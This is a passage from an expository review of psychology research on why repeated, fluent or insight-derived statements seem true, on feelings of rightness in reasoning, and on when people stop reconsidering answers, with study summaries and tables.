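The claim that concrete wording makes statements seem truer has held up worst. In 2010 Hansen and Wänke gave 46 people trivia statements in concrete versions (a poet "wrote" a play) and abstract versions (the play "is by" the poet). The concrete statements seemed truer, with a standardised effect of *dz* = 0.48, which is the average within-person difference divided by the standard deviation of those differences across people. If the differences are normally distributed, about 68% of people rate the concrete versions higher.

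Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019), in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated the experiment with advice from one of the original researchers. They registered the analysis in advance and used translations of the original 52 statements, but replaced some items about Switzerland with local ones for British and American participants. The classroom version gave a *dz* of 0.08 with 246 people, and the online version gave 0.11 with 220. Both 95% confidence intervals included zero and extended no higher than 0.22. At a *dz* of 0.1, only about 54% of people would rate the concrete versions higher.

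These results led Henderson to doubt other truth effects that depend on subtle changes in presentation. They undermine the general claim that anything that makes a statement easier to read also makes it more believable. Ease could still explain the effect of repetition, because repetition makes a statement's meaning easier to process as well as its letters. Mikell and Powell cite work by Kelley and Lindsay in which people saw an answer to a trivia question as better if they had recently encountered a related concept.

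### Learning that ease means false

People may take ease as a sign of truth because experience has taught them to. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, reasoned that different experience should then teach them the opposite. In the first of three experiments, making statements easier to process led participants to judge them as truer. The second included a learning phase in which easy statements tended to be false. Participants then judged easy statements to be less true than hard ones.

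The third experiment tested whether this lesson carried over to repetition. Participants learned from colour contrast that easily read statements tended to be false, then judged a mix of repeated and new statements. They rated the repeated statements as less true than the new ones. Familiarity, belief by default and referential theory do not easily explain this result, because a lesson about coloured text should not change how familiar a statement is, whether people believed it at first or how its concepts are linked. The result makes sense if colour and repetition produce the same feeling and people had learned to interpret it differently.

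The transfer from colour to repetition may not be reliable. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found that people who learned from colour contrast to treat ease as a sign of falsehood did not apply that lesson to repeated claims. People also had more difficulty learning the lesson from repetition than from contrast. They may be able to tell the two feelings of ease apart, or may have too much experience of repeated claims being true for a short lesson to undo.

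Unkelbach and Stahl (2009), in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, separated two ways repetition influences judgments of truth: a deliberate influence from remembering the statement and an automatic one from finding it easier to process. They concluded that people cannot help finding a repeated statement easier to process, but what they infer from that ease can change.

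*Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* supports this view in experiments that involved no training. Repetition made statements seem either truer or more fake, depending on the context of the judgement. When the researchers left the context unspecified, repetition made statements seem less false. The increase in perceived fakeness counts against the idea that ease merely feels pleasant and so nudges people towards a favourable answer.

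### Claims that people never read

A person who has come to believe a claim should also become more willing to accept what follows from it and less willing to accept what contradicts it. A paraphrase is the simplest example of something that follows from a claim, and rewording a claim does not remove the effect of repetition, as Silva, Garcia-Marques and Reber (2017) also found. According to Ye and colleagues, Udry and Barber argue that the meaning does have to stay the same for the effect to occur. On this view, if two statements mention the same things but relate them in inconsistent ways, reading one should not make the other seem truer. Easier access to the concepts or stronger links between them would therefore not be enough to produce the effect.

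Contradictions are a better test than paraphrases, since a paraphrase could seem truer just because its concepts are familiar, even if nobody believed the original. Mikell and Powell describe three small experiments in which people rated contradictions of earlier statements as less true than new statements. In Unkelbach and Rom's experiment, which had 89 participants, people also responded faster to the contradictions than to new statements. The contradictions were easier to process but less convincing, the opposite of what we would expect if people mistook ease for truth.

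However, participants might have had a good reason to believe the original statements. In two of the three experiments, the researchers asked people to judge qualities such as how interesting the statements were, without warning them that some were false. Many people would assume that a researcher was showing them facts.

Mikell and Powell designed three larger experiments to deal with this problem. They paired 24 false premises about history with claims that followed from them or conflicted with them. One premise, that the Tour de France had been held every year since 1903, implies the false claim that it continued through both world wars. Another, that no US astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986, conflicts with the true claim that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003. Readers would notice this conflict only if they inferred that astronauts were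 on board and would have died. Because the premises shared few words with the claims, wording could do little to make the claims familiar.

In each experiment, participants read some of the premises and later rated related claims on a six-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". The statistical model estimated two effects separately. The exposure coefficient measures the general increase in judged truth after reading a related premise, as familiarity or ease would produce. The implication coefficient measures how much ratings shifted in the logically correct direction, up for claims that follow from the premise and down for claims that conflict with it. Brackets show 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value according to the model.

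| Task at first reading | Implication coefficient | Exposure coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each statement true or false | 0.17 (0.02 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.09 to 0.23) |
| Rate how interesting it is | 0.38 (0.20 to 0.56) | 0.13 (−0.03 to 0.29) |
| Choose the more believable of two | 0.14 (0.01 to 0.27) | 0.12 (−0.01 to 0.24) |

Participants moved in the logical direction in each experiment, even though the researchers had told them that some statements were false. In the first experiment, they may have done so to be consistent, because they had already judged the premises and mostly called the statements they saw true. The second experiment replaced these truth judgments with interest ratings. The third reminded participants at every choice that the statements could be false and checked that they had understood this. Removing participants who suspected the purpose of the study left the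 result almost unchanged.

The influence is modest. When Mikell and Powell analysed the answers simply as "true" or "false", they estimated that a supporting premise would raise acceptance of an evenly balanced claim from 50% to about 57% in the first two experiments and 53% in the third, where the interval for the effect included zero. The estimate of 0.38 in the second experiment may be too high, because a quiz statement of doubtful truth should hardly affect related claims more than a supposed fact does. In a separate group, people who had been assured that the premises were facts came to believe them much more strongly, with a coefficient of 1.19, but their belief in the related claims shifted by only 0.35. All the tests took place in the same session as the first reading, so it is unclear how long the influence lasts.

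*Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements* (Zhou and Ding, 2025) extends the positive side of this result to conclusions people can draw from several statements. For example, people who read that one river is longer than a second, and the second longer than a third, can infer that the first is longer than the third. Greater belief in such inferences fits referential theory, but it is weaker evidence against misattributed ease than a fall in belief would be, because the inferred statement mentions the same rivers and so may also be easier to process.

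### What response times add

Truth ratings record a person's judgement but not how they reached it. Researchers can use a diffusion model to estimate that process from both answers and response times. In the model, a person gradually accumulates noisy evidence, and the running total moves back and forth between two boundaries, one for "true" and one for "false". The person answers when the total reaches a boundary.

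The *drift rate* is the average speed and direction of the marker. The *starting point* may lie closer to one boundary, which biases the person towards that answer before any evidence accumulates. The *boundary separation* is how much evidence the person requires before answering. *Nondecision time* is the time spent on everything outside the decision, mainly reading the statement and pressing a key.

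Suppose that the "false" boundary is at 0 and the "true" boundary at *a*, and that the random movement has a standard deviation of 1 after one second. If the marker starts halfway between the boundaries and has drift rate *v*, the chance of answering "true" is:

1 / (1 + e^(−*va*))

With no drift and a starting point *z*, the chance of a "true" answer is *z*/*a*. Suppose *a* is 2 and the starting point is 1. Raising the drift rate from 0 to 0.2 increases "true" answers from 50% to 60%. Keeping the drift rate at 0 and moving the starting point to 1.2 has the same effect. Someone who looked only at the answers could not tell these changes apart, but the response times differ.

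| Change | "True" answers | Average time for "true" | Average time for "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2.00 s | 2.00 s |
| Nondecision time falls by 0.2 s | 50% | 1.80 s | 1.80 s |
| Starting point moves towards "true" | 60% | 1.85 s | 2.12 s |
| Evidence drifts towards "true" | 60% | 1.99 s | 1.99 s |

A starting point shifted towards "true" makes "true" answers faster than "false" ones because the marker has less distance to cover. A drift towards "true" makes "true" answers more common, but not faster than "false" ones. Signal detection theory counts either change as a response bias if it affects true and false statements equally, whereas a diffusion model can separate the two.

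In *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) fitted such a model to the judgements of 75 people, who saw new and repeated statements after ten minutes and after a week. Repetition shortened nondecision time, moved the starting point towards "true" and increased the drift rate. All three effects were weaker after a week. Stump and colleagues interpret the shorter nondecision time as perceptual fluency and the higher drift rate as conceptual fluency.

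Their second experiment, with 81 people, separated reading from judging. Participants first read a new or repeated question and then judged a one-word answer to it. They read repeated questions faster. When the model used only the time they took to respond to the answer, the bias towards "true" remained but the effect on drift disappeared. The effect on drift returned when the model included reading time, so people may begin gathering evidence while they are still reading the question. The bias towards "true" is the firmer finding, because the drift result depends on when the researchers start timing.

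The model cannot show which explanation is right. Evidence for "true" could accumulate faster because of a feeling of ease, better-linked concepts, or a belief that remained after the first reading. But the finding makes it unlikely that repetition affects only one stage of the judgement.

### Do the explanations exclude one another?

Misattributed ease best explains how a lesson about coloured text could reverse the effect of repetition, if that result holds up. It cannot explain why people doubt a contradiction of an earlier claim even though they process it more quickly than a new claim. To doubt it, they must have kept some of the earlier claim's meaning, as both belief by default and referential theory propose. Mikell and Powell prefer to describe this in terms of beliefs and inferences rather than networks of concepts, but their experiments do not decide between the two, because a belief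 about the Tour de France, for example, could be stored as linked concepts in memory.

These explanations are compatible. Ye and colleagues describe referential theory as an alternative to fluency that does not exclude it, because well-linked concepts are easier to retrieve and process. Coherence in memory may therefore help produce this ease. Mikell and Powell likewise think that the effect on implied claims operates alongside the effect of fluency. The evidence is only against the versions in which repetition works through ease alone or through forgotten sources alone. Cues that a statement is false can reverse the average effect of repetition, so people do not inevitably go on believing what they read.

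The balance between these mechanisms probably changes as memory fades. In one of the three small experiments on contradictions, Garcia-Marques and colleagues tested people either immediately or after a week. Those tested immediately doubted statements that contradicted what they had just read. Those tested a week later were more likely to believe such statements, as the paper's title, *Hearing a statement now and believing the opposite later*, describes. They may still have found the topic familiar but forgotten which version they had read.

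## When does a first answer feel right, and what does the feeling do?

People also judge their own answers partly by ease. The faster an answer comes to mind, the more right it tends to feel, and people spend less time reconsidering answers that feel more right. But speed accounts for only a small part of the feeling, and people are often somewhat less sure of a wrong first answer than of a right one.

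### An answer and a feeling about it

Many psychologists distinguish intuition, which is fast and takes little effort, from deliberation, which is slow and takes concentration. In the standard account, intuition supplies a first answer and deliberation sometimes corrects it. That account doesn't explain why people reconsider some first answers and keep others. Thompson (2010), in *INSTINCT VS REASON*, proposed that an intuition consists of an answer and a judgement of how right it feels, and that the strength of that feeling determines whether the person deliberates.

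The feeling of rightness depends on cues such as speed, so it can mislead. A student in an exam may keep a wrong answer because it came quickly, or waste time on a right one because it came slowly.

Some psychologists doubt that intuition and deliberation are separate kinds of thinking, and others think that they operate at the same time. Ackerman and Thompson argue that the account holds either way, because some answers still come sooner than others and people have to decide whether to stop at the first one.

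### The two-response experiments

The two-response procedure records what researchers need to test the account: a person's first answer, how right it felt and what the person did next. *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* (Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang, 2023) reports an experiment in which 40 students judged 48 short arguments. One was roughly that tigers eat meat and animals that eat meat are carnivores, so tigers are carnivores. Students first clicked "yes" or "no" as fast as they could to say whether the conclusion followed. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely that answer was to be correct. Finally, they saw the argument again and took as long as they liked to answer a second time.

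The two-response procedure has two weaknesses. People may deliberate before giving their first answer, so researchers often set a deadline or make participants hold something else in memory while they answer. People may also stick to their first answer to look consistent. To check for this, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, gave the same trivia questions to a separate group who answered only once, without time pressure. That group got 63.9% right, and people in the two-response experiment got 64.9% right on their second attempt, so answering twice seems to have little effect on the final answer.

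Valerie Thompson, Jamie Prowse Turner and Gordon Pennycook used the procedure in four experiments in 2011, each with a different task. The first two used conditional reasoning, in which people decide what follows from "if–then" statements. In all four, people spent longer rethinking answers that had felt less right, and were more likely to change them. Faster first answers also felt more right.

The third experiment used base-rate problems. A researcher might say that a group contains 995 nurses and 5 engineers, then describe a member who enjoys mathematics and builds model aircraft. The numbers make a nurse more likely, but the description better fits an engineer. Wang and Thompson (2019) report in *Fluency and Feeling of Rightness* that people answered these problems more slowly than problems in which the numbers and the description agreed. Their answers also felt less right, and they spent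 longer rethinking them and changed them more often.

The fourth experiment showed how a shortcut can make an answer feel right whether or not it is logical. Suppose that some artists are beekeepers and all chemists are artists. Many people conclude that some beekeepers are chemists. This does not follow, because the artists who keep bees may not include any chemists. People often give the conclusion the same quantifier as the less informative premise, here "some" rather than "all", which makes this conclusion easy to reach. Ackerman and Thompson report that people judged conclusions that fit this pattern faster than others, felt more sure of their judgements and reconsidered them less, whether or not the conclusions were valid.

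### How much of the feeling comes from speed?

Stewart and colleagues' data show how closely the feeling goes with reconsideration.

| | First answer kept | First answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Average feeling of rightness (1 to 7) | 5.35 | 3.86 |
| Average time spent rethinking | 11.4 s | 20.1 s |

When students felt more strongly that an answer was right, they tended to spend less time rethinking it (average within-student correlation −0.44). They also tended to feel surer of answers they began sooner, but this relationship was much weaker (−0.17). Based on the squared correlations, speed accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the feeling of rightness, while the feeling accounted for about 19% of the variation in rethinking time.

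The 3% probably understates the role of ease. Students were answering as fast as they could, which limited how much their times could differ, and the start of a mouse movement is a rough measure of when an answer comes to mind. Even so, speed cannot be the only factor. In *It's Time to Opt Out*, Ackerman (2026) cites a correlation of −0.42 between time and confidence as an example from other work, which corresponds to about 18% of the variance. Ackerman argues that the relationship should be very strong if people judged their answers by effort alone.

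Stewart and colleagues also asked which part of the response time matters. On half the trials they slowed the mouse, so that clicking an answer took about three seconds longer. The average feeling of rightness was 5.12 at normal speed and 5.10 with the slow mouse, and rethinking time was almost the same. Students changed 15% of their answers at normal speed and 19% with the slow mouse, a difference too uncertain to interpret. The feeling therefore seems to depend on how easily people think of an answer rather than on how long they take to report it.

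However, the students knew that the mouse would sometimes be slow and may have allowed for it. An unexplained delay might have shaken their confidence. But people do not always allow for a difficulty when they know its cause. Stewart and colleagues cite a study in which people wrote down words with either hand. The participants judged the words from their weaker hand to be less memorable, although they recalled them just as well and almost certainly knew why the writing was difficult.

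Several other cues contribute to the feeling. Ackerman and Thompson report that it is weaker when a problem suggests conflicting answers or contains unfamiliar terms. People can also think they already know an answer because the question looks familiar. In a study by Reder and Ritter, people who had practised sums such as 23 + 27 were misled by the familiar numbers in 23 × 27 into thinking they could recall the answer without calculating it. People can also mistake having many ideas for being close to a solution. Ackerman and Beller gave people sets of three words and asked whether another word linked all three. Half the sets had no solution. People were more likely to think a set was solvable if its words brought many associations to mind, even though the associations did not help.

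### Does the feeling itself end the search?

A hard problem may produce a slow answer, a weak feeling of rightness and a long period of rethinking without the feeling causing the rethinking. To test whether it does, researchers need to change the feeling while keeping the problem and the speed of the answer the same.

Wang and Thompson tried to do this with anchoring, the tendency for an arbitrary number to influence a later estimate. Participants judged 32 logical arguments. After each answer, they saw a question containing a randomly chosen percentage, either high (80% or 90%) or low (10% or 20%). They then rated how right their answer felt from 0 to 100 and said whether they wanted to try again. The high numbers raised the ratings but had no effect on how often people wanted to try again. When people answered slowly, they tended to give lower ratings and were more likely to want to try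 again.

One explanation is that people decide whether to reconsider an answer by how easily it came, and that the feeling of rightness merely accompanies this ease. Another is that the random numbers changed how people used the rating scale but not how they felt. Wang and Thompson's experiments cannot distinguish the two. Wang and Thompson cite a memory experiment by Yang and colleagues in which random numbers influenced which word pairs people chose to study again, so ratings and decisions can sometimes shift together. In their own study, the decision was also hypothetical in practice, since nobody got to answer the problems again.

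It is therefore well established that the feeling predicts reconsideration, but less certain that the feeling causes it. Cortial, Prado and Caparos, in *Reconceptualizing Metacognitive Experience in Dual‐Process Reasoning*, suggest that emotion is the trigger. If reconsideration instead depends directly on how easily the answer came to mind, getting people to report lower confidence would not necessarily make them check their answers.

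### Accepting less certain answers as time passes

When the first answer does not feel right enough, people keep working, and they are usually less confident in answers that took longer. This is evidence against the simplest theory of how they decide when to stop, which is that they set a target level of confidence and continue until they reach it. If they did that, their final confidence would be about the same however long they took.

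People may be less confident in slower answers because they treat slowness as a sign of error. Ackerman (2013), in *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving*, proposed another explanation, the diminishing criterion model. In this model, people become more confident as they work on a problem, but they also become willing to accept an answer with less confidence.

Suppose a person's confidence in an answer rises by half a percentage point per second. The person could stop thinking when confidence reaches a fixed target of 85%, or could start with a target of 90% and lower it by half a point per second.

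| Confidence at the start | Stops with a fixed target | Stops with a falling target |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | After 10 s, at 85% | After 10 s, at 85% |
| 50% | After 70 s, at 85% | After 40 s, at 70% |
| 20% | After 130 s, at 85% | After 70 s, at 55% |

Confidence rises during every attempt. But if a person settles for less confidence as time passes, their slowest answers are still the least confident, even though they never treat slowness as evidence against an answer.

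Ackerman tested the model by asking 44 students to find a word that goes with three others. For "pine", "crab" and "sauce", the answer is "apple". The students rated their confidence after three seconds and then every 15 seconds until they answered. Their confidence rose during each attempt, yet they ended up less confident in slower answers. In one group, students' early ratings averaged 33% on the second-fastest quarter of problems, and they kept working. On the slowest quarter, they submitted answers with the same average confidence, 33%.

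Half of the students were allowed to answer "don't know", but they still submitted answers in which they had little confidence. They took 57 seconds on average to choose "don't know", longer than they took to submit an answer. In a second experiment, 40 students worked on 12 misleading problems, including the bat-and-ball problem. Only six of the 20 students who were allowed to say "don't know" did so, although that group got just 47% of the problems right. People seem to have little reason to give up when they have a tempting answer.

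The first impression still matters during a long attempt. Ackerman and Thompson note that the earliest confidence rating is a good predictor of how long someone will spend on a problem. *Using confidence and consensuality to predict time invested in problem solving*, by Ackerman, Torgovitsky and Yom-Tov, later applied the model to the time people spend on real web searches.

Ackerman has now added a rule that people give up when their confidence falls below a threshold that stays the same over time. In the first of three experiments, participants completed verbal analogies, rated their confidence and then chose whether to submit or withdraw each answer. They earned two points for a correct answer and lost two for a wrong one. The table gives the results for the three groups that could withdraw answers.

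| | Submitted answers | Withdrawn answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% to 81% | 30% to 39% |
| Share correct | 74% to 77% | 30% to 37% |
| Correlation between time and confidence | −0.29 to −0.40 | −0.06 to 0.10 |

With these payoffs, an answer is worth submitting only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. On average, people were therefore right to withdraw the answers they did, and their confidence was a useful guide. The evidence that the threshold stays constant is weaker. People withdrew only about 13% to 15% of their answers, or around four or five each, so the correlations for individuals are very imprecise.

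### Does hard-to-read print make people think?

If an easy answer discourages thought, making a problem harder to read might encourage it. Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer, Nicholas Epley and Rebecca Eyre reported evidence for this in 2007. In their best-known experiment, 40 Princeton students took the three-item Cognitive Reflection Test in either clear or faint print. Of those who read the clear print, 90% got at least one item wrong, compared with 35% of those who read the faint print. The researchers concluded that difficulty in reading makes people less confident in their first answer and so prompts them to analyse the problem.

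*The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues* (Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues, 2013) did not confirm this. In five experiments with similar reasoning problems, hard-to-read print had no effect on the feeling of rightness, later confidence or accuracy. People spent more time on the problems but did not change their answers. In two further experiments, hard-to-read print improved scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, but only among people of high cognitive ability. Alter and colleagues had recruited at prestigious universities, so Thompson and colleagues suggested that hard-to-read print makes everyone think longer but helps only the most able.

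That compromise did not hold up in 2015, when Andrew Meyer and colleagues, including Thompson and Ackerman, combined the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. Hard-to-read print had no effect on the share of problems people solved, and it did not help people of high ability either. The original result came from a small sample and the later exception from one subgroup, and both kinds of finding often fail to reappear in larger data sets. Hard-to-read print may slow people down slightly, but we have no good reason to expect it to improve their reasoning.

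The failure of the font effect barely weakens Thompson's account, which concerns how easily people produce an answer rather than how easily they read the question. Someone can struggle to read the bat-and-ball problem and still think of 10 cents as soon as they finish. In the 2013 experiments, the speed of the first answer predicted the feeling of rightness independently of how hard the print was to read.

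### What first answers get right

The research so far might suggest that intuition supplies tempting errors and deliberation corrects them. Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) drew on this view to argue that people who reach the right answer by deliberating know both the tempting answer and the correct one, so they have better grounds for confidence than people who stop at their intuition and know only that answer.

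Many people who end up with the right answer had it from the start. Beucler and colleagues cite Thompson, Pennycook and Trippas (2018) among the evidence that good reasoners tend to have accurate intuitions, rather than a special skill at correcting wrong ones. Practice can help produce such intuitions. In Raoelison and De Neys's experiment, a minority of participants worked out the bat-and-ball problem and then got later versions right on their first attempt.

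Beucler and colleagues found quick correct answers in a task that requires no arithmetic or formal logic. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, although Noah built the Ark. In the first of three experiments, 100 people answered 20 trivia questions, half of which contained a similar wrong name or word. They had five seconds to give a first answer while remembering a pattern of crosses, and could then reconsider without a time limit. The correct response to a question with a wrong name or word was that it could not be answered as worded.

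| First answer | Final answer | Share of distorted questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 62.9% |
| Wrong | Right | 16.7% |
| Right | Right | 19.2% |
| Right | Wrong | 1.2% |

People were right about 20% of the time at first and 36% after reconsidering, so more than half of the correct final answers had been correct from the start. Participants don't seem to have been guessing at first, although 20% is close to what guessing among four options would produce. People who guess should choose each option about equally often, but participants chose the option that was wrong for both versions of the question only about 4% of the time, and "don't know" about 7% of the time.

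Most people missed most of the errors, even though the instructions told them that some questions were impossible to answer and an option on the screen reminded them every time. A person reading a newspaper gets no such warning, so the result may overstate how well people intuitively notice errors in everyday life.

In all three experiments, Beucler and colleagues found that people who gave the wrong answer were still less confident than they were on ordinary questions, even when they had little chance to deliberate. Both accuracy and this sensitivity to error tended to depend on how closely the wrong word resembled the right one. The error is easy to miss when Moses replaces Noah because both are male leaders from the Bible. People may notice only that the question seems slightly odd, but even that is a useful warning.

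Reasoning problems can produce similar doubts. *The influence of conflict monitoring on meta-reasoning and response times* reports two experiments with base-rate problems in which people were slower and less confident when the numbers and the description conflicted, whichever answer they gave. This shows they noticed the conflict, but not that they knew which answer was right.

In *Feelings of error in reasoning*, Gangemi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Mancini looked for a more specific feeling of having made a mistake. They gave 145 Italian students a version of the bat-and-ball problem about either a stamp and an envelope or a magazine and a banana. The students then filled in a questionnaire, scored from 0 to 24, about any unpleasant sense that they had not solved the problem as they should. In a second study, 148 students chose between the correct answer and the tempting one instead of producing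 their own.

| | Average score after a wrong answer | Average score after a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Students produced an answer | 16.5 | 8.8 |
| Students chose between two answers | 14.2 | 11.3 |

The difference was about 1.6 standard deviations when students produced the answer, but only about 0.6 when they chose between two. Seeing both answers may have made the right one seem more doubtful and the wrong one more familiar. People who evaluate someone else's answers may therefore get a weaker warning than people who work out their own.

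Part of the feeling of error probably reflects the difficulty of the problem. Students who solved it correctly still scored 8.8 for this feeling, compared with about 2 on an easy control problem. The questionnaire may also have created some of the doubt it measured, because students read a description of the feeling before reporting whether they had felt it.

People can have such doubts and still be seriously overconfident. *Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2021) reports that people who gave more of the tempting wrong answers on the Cognitive Reflection Test overestimated their performance more. Suppose someone is 95% confident on easy problems, which they always get right, and 80% confident on misleading ones, which they always get wrong. Their resolution is excellent, because their confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. But they are still far too confident on the misleading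 problems, and 80% may be enough for them to stop thinking about the problem.

People often keep a wrong answer even when they have doubts and unlimited time. In Beucler and colleagues' first experiment, participants corrected only about one in five of their wrong first answers to distorted questions. Ability may matter. In a study Ackerman and Thompson describe, conflicting answers had more effect on how long people rethought and how often they changed their minds if they had greater cognitive capacity. Gangemi and colleagues did not let their students revise their answers, so it remains unclear whether a feeling of error leads people to reconsider. Ackerman and Thompson also leave open whether the feeling of error is a separate feeling or a very weak feeling of rightness.

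## Do sudden insights and satisfying explanations signal truth?

An insight, or aha moment, is the experience of suddenly reaching an answer that seems certain. It is a fairly good sign that someone has solved a puzzle correctly. But people also have aha moments about wrong answers, and solving a puzzle inside a claim can make the claim itself seem truer. Similarly, people can find an explanation satisfying when it explains nothing, or feel that they understand something they cannot explain.

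### Aha moments and unrelated claims

Hard problems usually take longer to answer, so it is difficult to tell whether speed itself makes an answer seem right. In 2010, Sascha Topolinski and Rolf Reber avoided this difficulty by supplying the answers and choosing the delay before each one appeared, so that the delay did not depend on how hard the problem was. As Ackerman and Thompson describe, participants saw an anagram, an equation or three words to link with a fourth, followed by a proposed solution, and judged whether the solution was correct. They accepted solutions that appeared 50 milliseconds after the problem more often than those that appeared after 150 or 300 milliseconds, whether or not the solutions were correct.

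Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, tested whether an aha moment could make an unrelated claim seem true. Participants rated the truth of statements, some with a scrambled word, such as "iliuthm is the lightest of metals" (method described in McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026, *The Aha! Glow*). A statement got a higher truth rating if participants had solved its anagram than if it was printed normally, even when it was false. The effect was largest when solving the anagram produced an aha moment (*d* = 0.63).

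*Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022), by much the same team, tested claims that nobody can prove. Participants saw unfinished claims such as "Free will is a powerful ____", with the scrambled letters "oinliusl" underneath, and had 15 seconds to find the missing word, "illusion". They then rated the completed claim from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true) and reported whether they had had an aha moment. A control group only read the claims. The researchers recruited 1,500 people, then another 1,500 to repeat the experiment.

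| Average truth rating | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| No anagram | 5.75 | 6.22 |
| Anagram without an aha moment | 6.35 | 6.52 |
| Anagram with an aha moment | 7.21 | 7.34 |

The difference between the groups may be partly an artefact of who was excluded. The researchers left out people who solved none or all of the anagrams, or who reported an aha moment on every trial or on none. These rules could only remove people from the anagram group, which ended up with about 440 members in each sample, compared with about 800 in the control group. The difference within the anagram group may arise because people who already think free will is an illusion find the missing word sooner and feel a stronger aha.

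A further experiment addresses some of these doubts. Some participants again solved the anagram while looking at the unfinished claim. Others unscrambled the word on its own, with a hint, and waited ten seconds before seeing the claim. The average rating was 6.94 without the delay and 5.98 with it. People who rated every claim before solving any anagrams gave an average rating of 5.90. The researchers assigned people to these conditions at random, so prior beliefs are unlikely to explain the difference of nearly a point. However, the analysis included only 676 of the 1,564 people recruited.

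Besides having no delay, the people who solved the anagram beside the claim were the only ones who had completed the claim themselves, which might make it more persuasive even without an aha moment. Among correctly solved anagrams, Laukkonen and colleagues found that aha moments did not increase belief significantly more without the delay than with it. Solving a word inside a claim probably makes the claim seem truer, but it is less certain that the feeling of insight is the reason. Warren, writing for the British Psychological Society, suggests that advertisers may already benefit from something similar when they put small riddles on posters.

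### How accurate are insights?

People's insights into puzzles are often right. Ellis, Robison and Brewer (2021), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, gave more than 400 people three kinds of puzzle in which several clues point to one answer, including remote associates, in which people look for a word that goes with three others. Participants reported whether they had reached each answer by insight or by analysis.

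| Puzzle | Insight answers correct | Analytic answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Remote associates | 63% | 38% |
| TriBond | 38% | 19% |
| LocBond | 63% | 34% |

*Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* (Threadgold, Marsh and Ball, 2018) summarises work by Salvi and colleagues, who found that answers reached by insight were more accurate than answers reached by analysis in four types of puzzle. Salvi and colleagues think that an insight arrives complete or not at all, so people waiting for one tend to run out of time without answering. People who work in steps may submit a half-finished answer as a guess when time runs short. These guesses would lower the accuracy of analytic answers even if analysis worked just as well when people finished it, so the difference in accuracy does not prove that waiting for an insight is a better way to solve puzzles.

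The anagram experiments are consistent with insights tending to be right, because the insight is about the anagram's solution, not the claim that contains it. Seeing that "iliuthm" spells "lithium" is a good reason to feel sure of the word, but not to believe that lithium is the lightest metal. Laukkonen and colleagues propose that people learn to trust the feeling of insight because their insights tend to be right, and then misattribute that feeling to whatever claim they are reading.

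They also argue that ease of processing cannot fully explain the effect, since a scrambled word makes a claim harder to read. That objection counts against a simple version of the fluency account, but a sudden change from difficulty to ease might still make a claim seem true. Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, suggest that people use several cues, including ease and pleasure, to judge whether they have had an aha moment. They gave 377 students four puzzles that usually require people to abandon their first approach. If an aha moment reflected a new understanding of the problem, it should have been strongest after a false start, but it was strongest when the first move was correct. Some students may have reached a new understanding before they reported a first move, but the result is consistent with students responding partly to ease and success.

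### When insights are wrong

An insight can only be as good as the knowledge behind it. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) deliberately induced false insights. In the first experiment, 150 students studied lists of related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling". They then solved anagrams, including one that looked like "gardener" but whose solution was "endanger". Students gave a wrong answer with an aha moment on 37% of these misleading anagrams, compared with 7% to 9% of the others. The second experiment separated the effect of studying related words from the effect of the anagram's resemblance to the wrong answer.

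| | Anagram resembled the wrong word | Anagram scrambled at random |
|---|---|---|
| Related words studied first | 24% | 12% |
| Random words studied first | 7% | 9% |

The trick therefore worked best when people already had an idea in mind and then saw something that seemed to match it. Some participants may have reasoned that the answers probably related to the list. If so, the answers came to them less suddenly than the researchers supposed. The intensity of the feeling was little help in spotting errors. Students in the first experiment rated it, on a scale from 1 to 10, at an average of 5.8 for false insights and 6.1 for true ones.

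People may also be slow to give up a false insight. In an experiment reported in *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty* (2024), participants compared their own answers with the correct ones and sometimes marked a wrong answer as right. Their aha ratings were higher on those trials than when they acknowledged the mistake (3.29 versus 2.44). This is only a correlation. A nearly correct answer could both feel more like a solution and be easier to mistake for the correct answer.

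How well insight predicts accuracy also depends on the type of problem. *Insight Is Not in the Problem* (Webb, Little and Cropper, 2016) reported a correlation of 0.40 between insight and accuracy on remote associates and classic insight problems, but only 0.24 on problems that people usually solve by analysis. McGuinness and colleagues compared remote associates with a task that has no single answer, in which people thought of creative uses for a brick, a tin can or a cardboard box. The average correlation between the strength of a person's insight and the quality of the answer was 0.59 on remote associates and 0.16 on the creative task. For each extra point of insight on a scale from 0 to 10, people rated their own ideas 0.27 points more creative on a five-point scale, while independent judges rated them only 0.08 points higher.

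Professional writers seem to make a similar mistake. In diary data that McGuinness and colleagues reanalysed, 53 writers gave their aha ideas an average of 5.1 out of 7 for creativity on the day and 4.6 six months later. Among 45 physicists, the average for aha ideas rose from 4.0 to 4.5. McGuinness and colleagues suggest that physicists can compare an idea with a definite answer, while writers have no such standard when the idea arrives. But writers and physicists differ in many other ways, and both groups were rating their own ideas.

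### Sensing that things fit together

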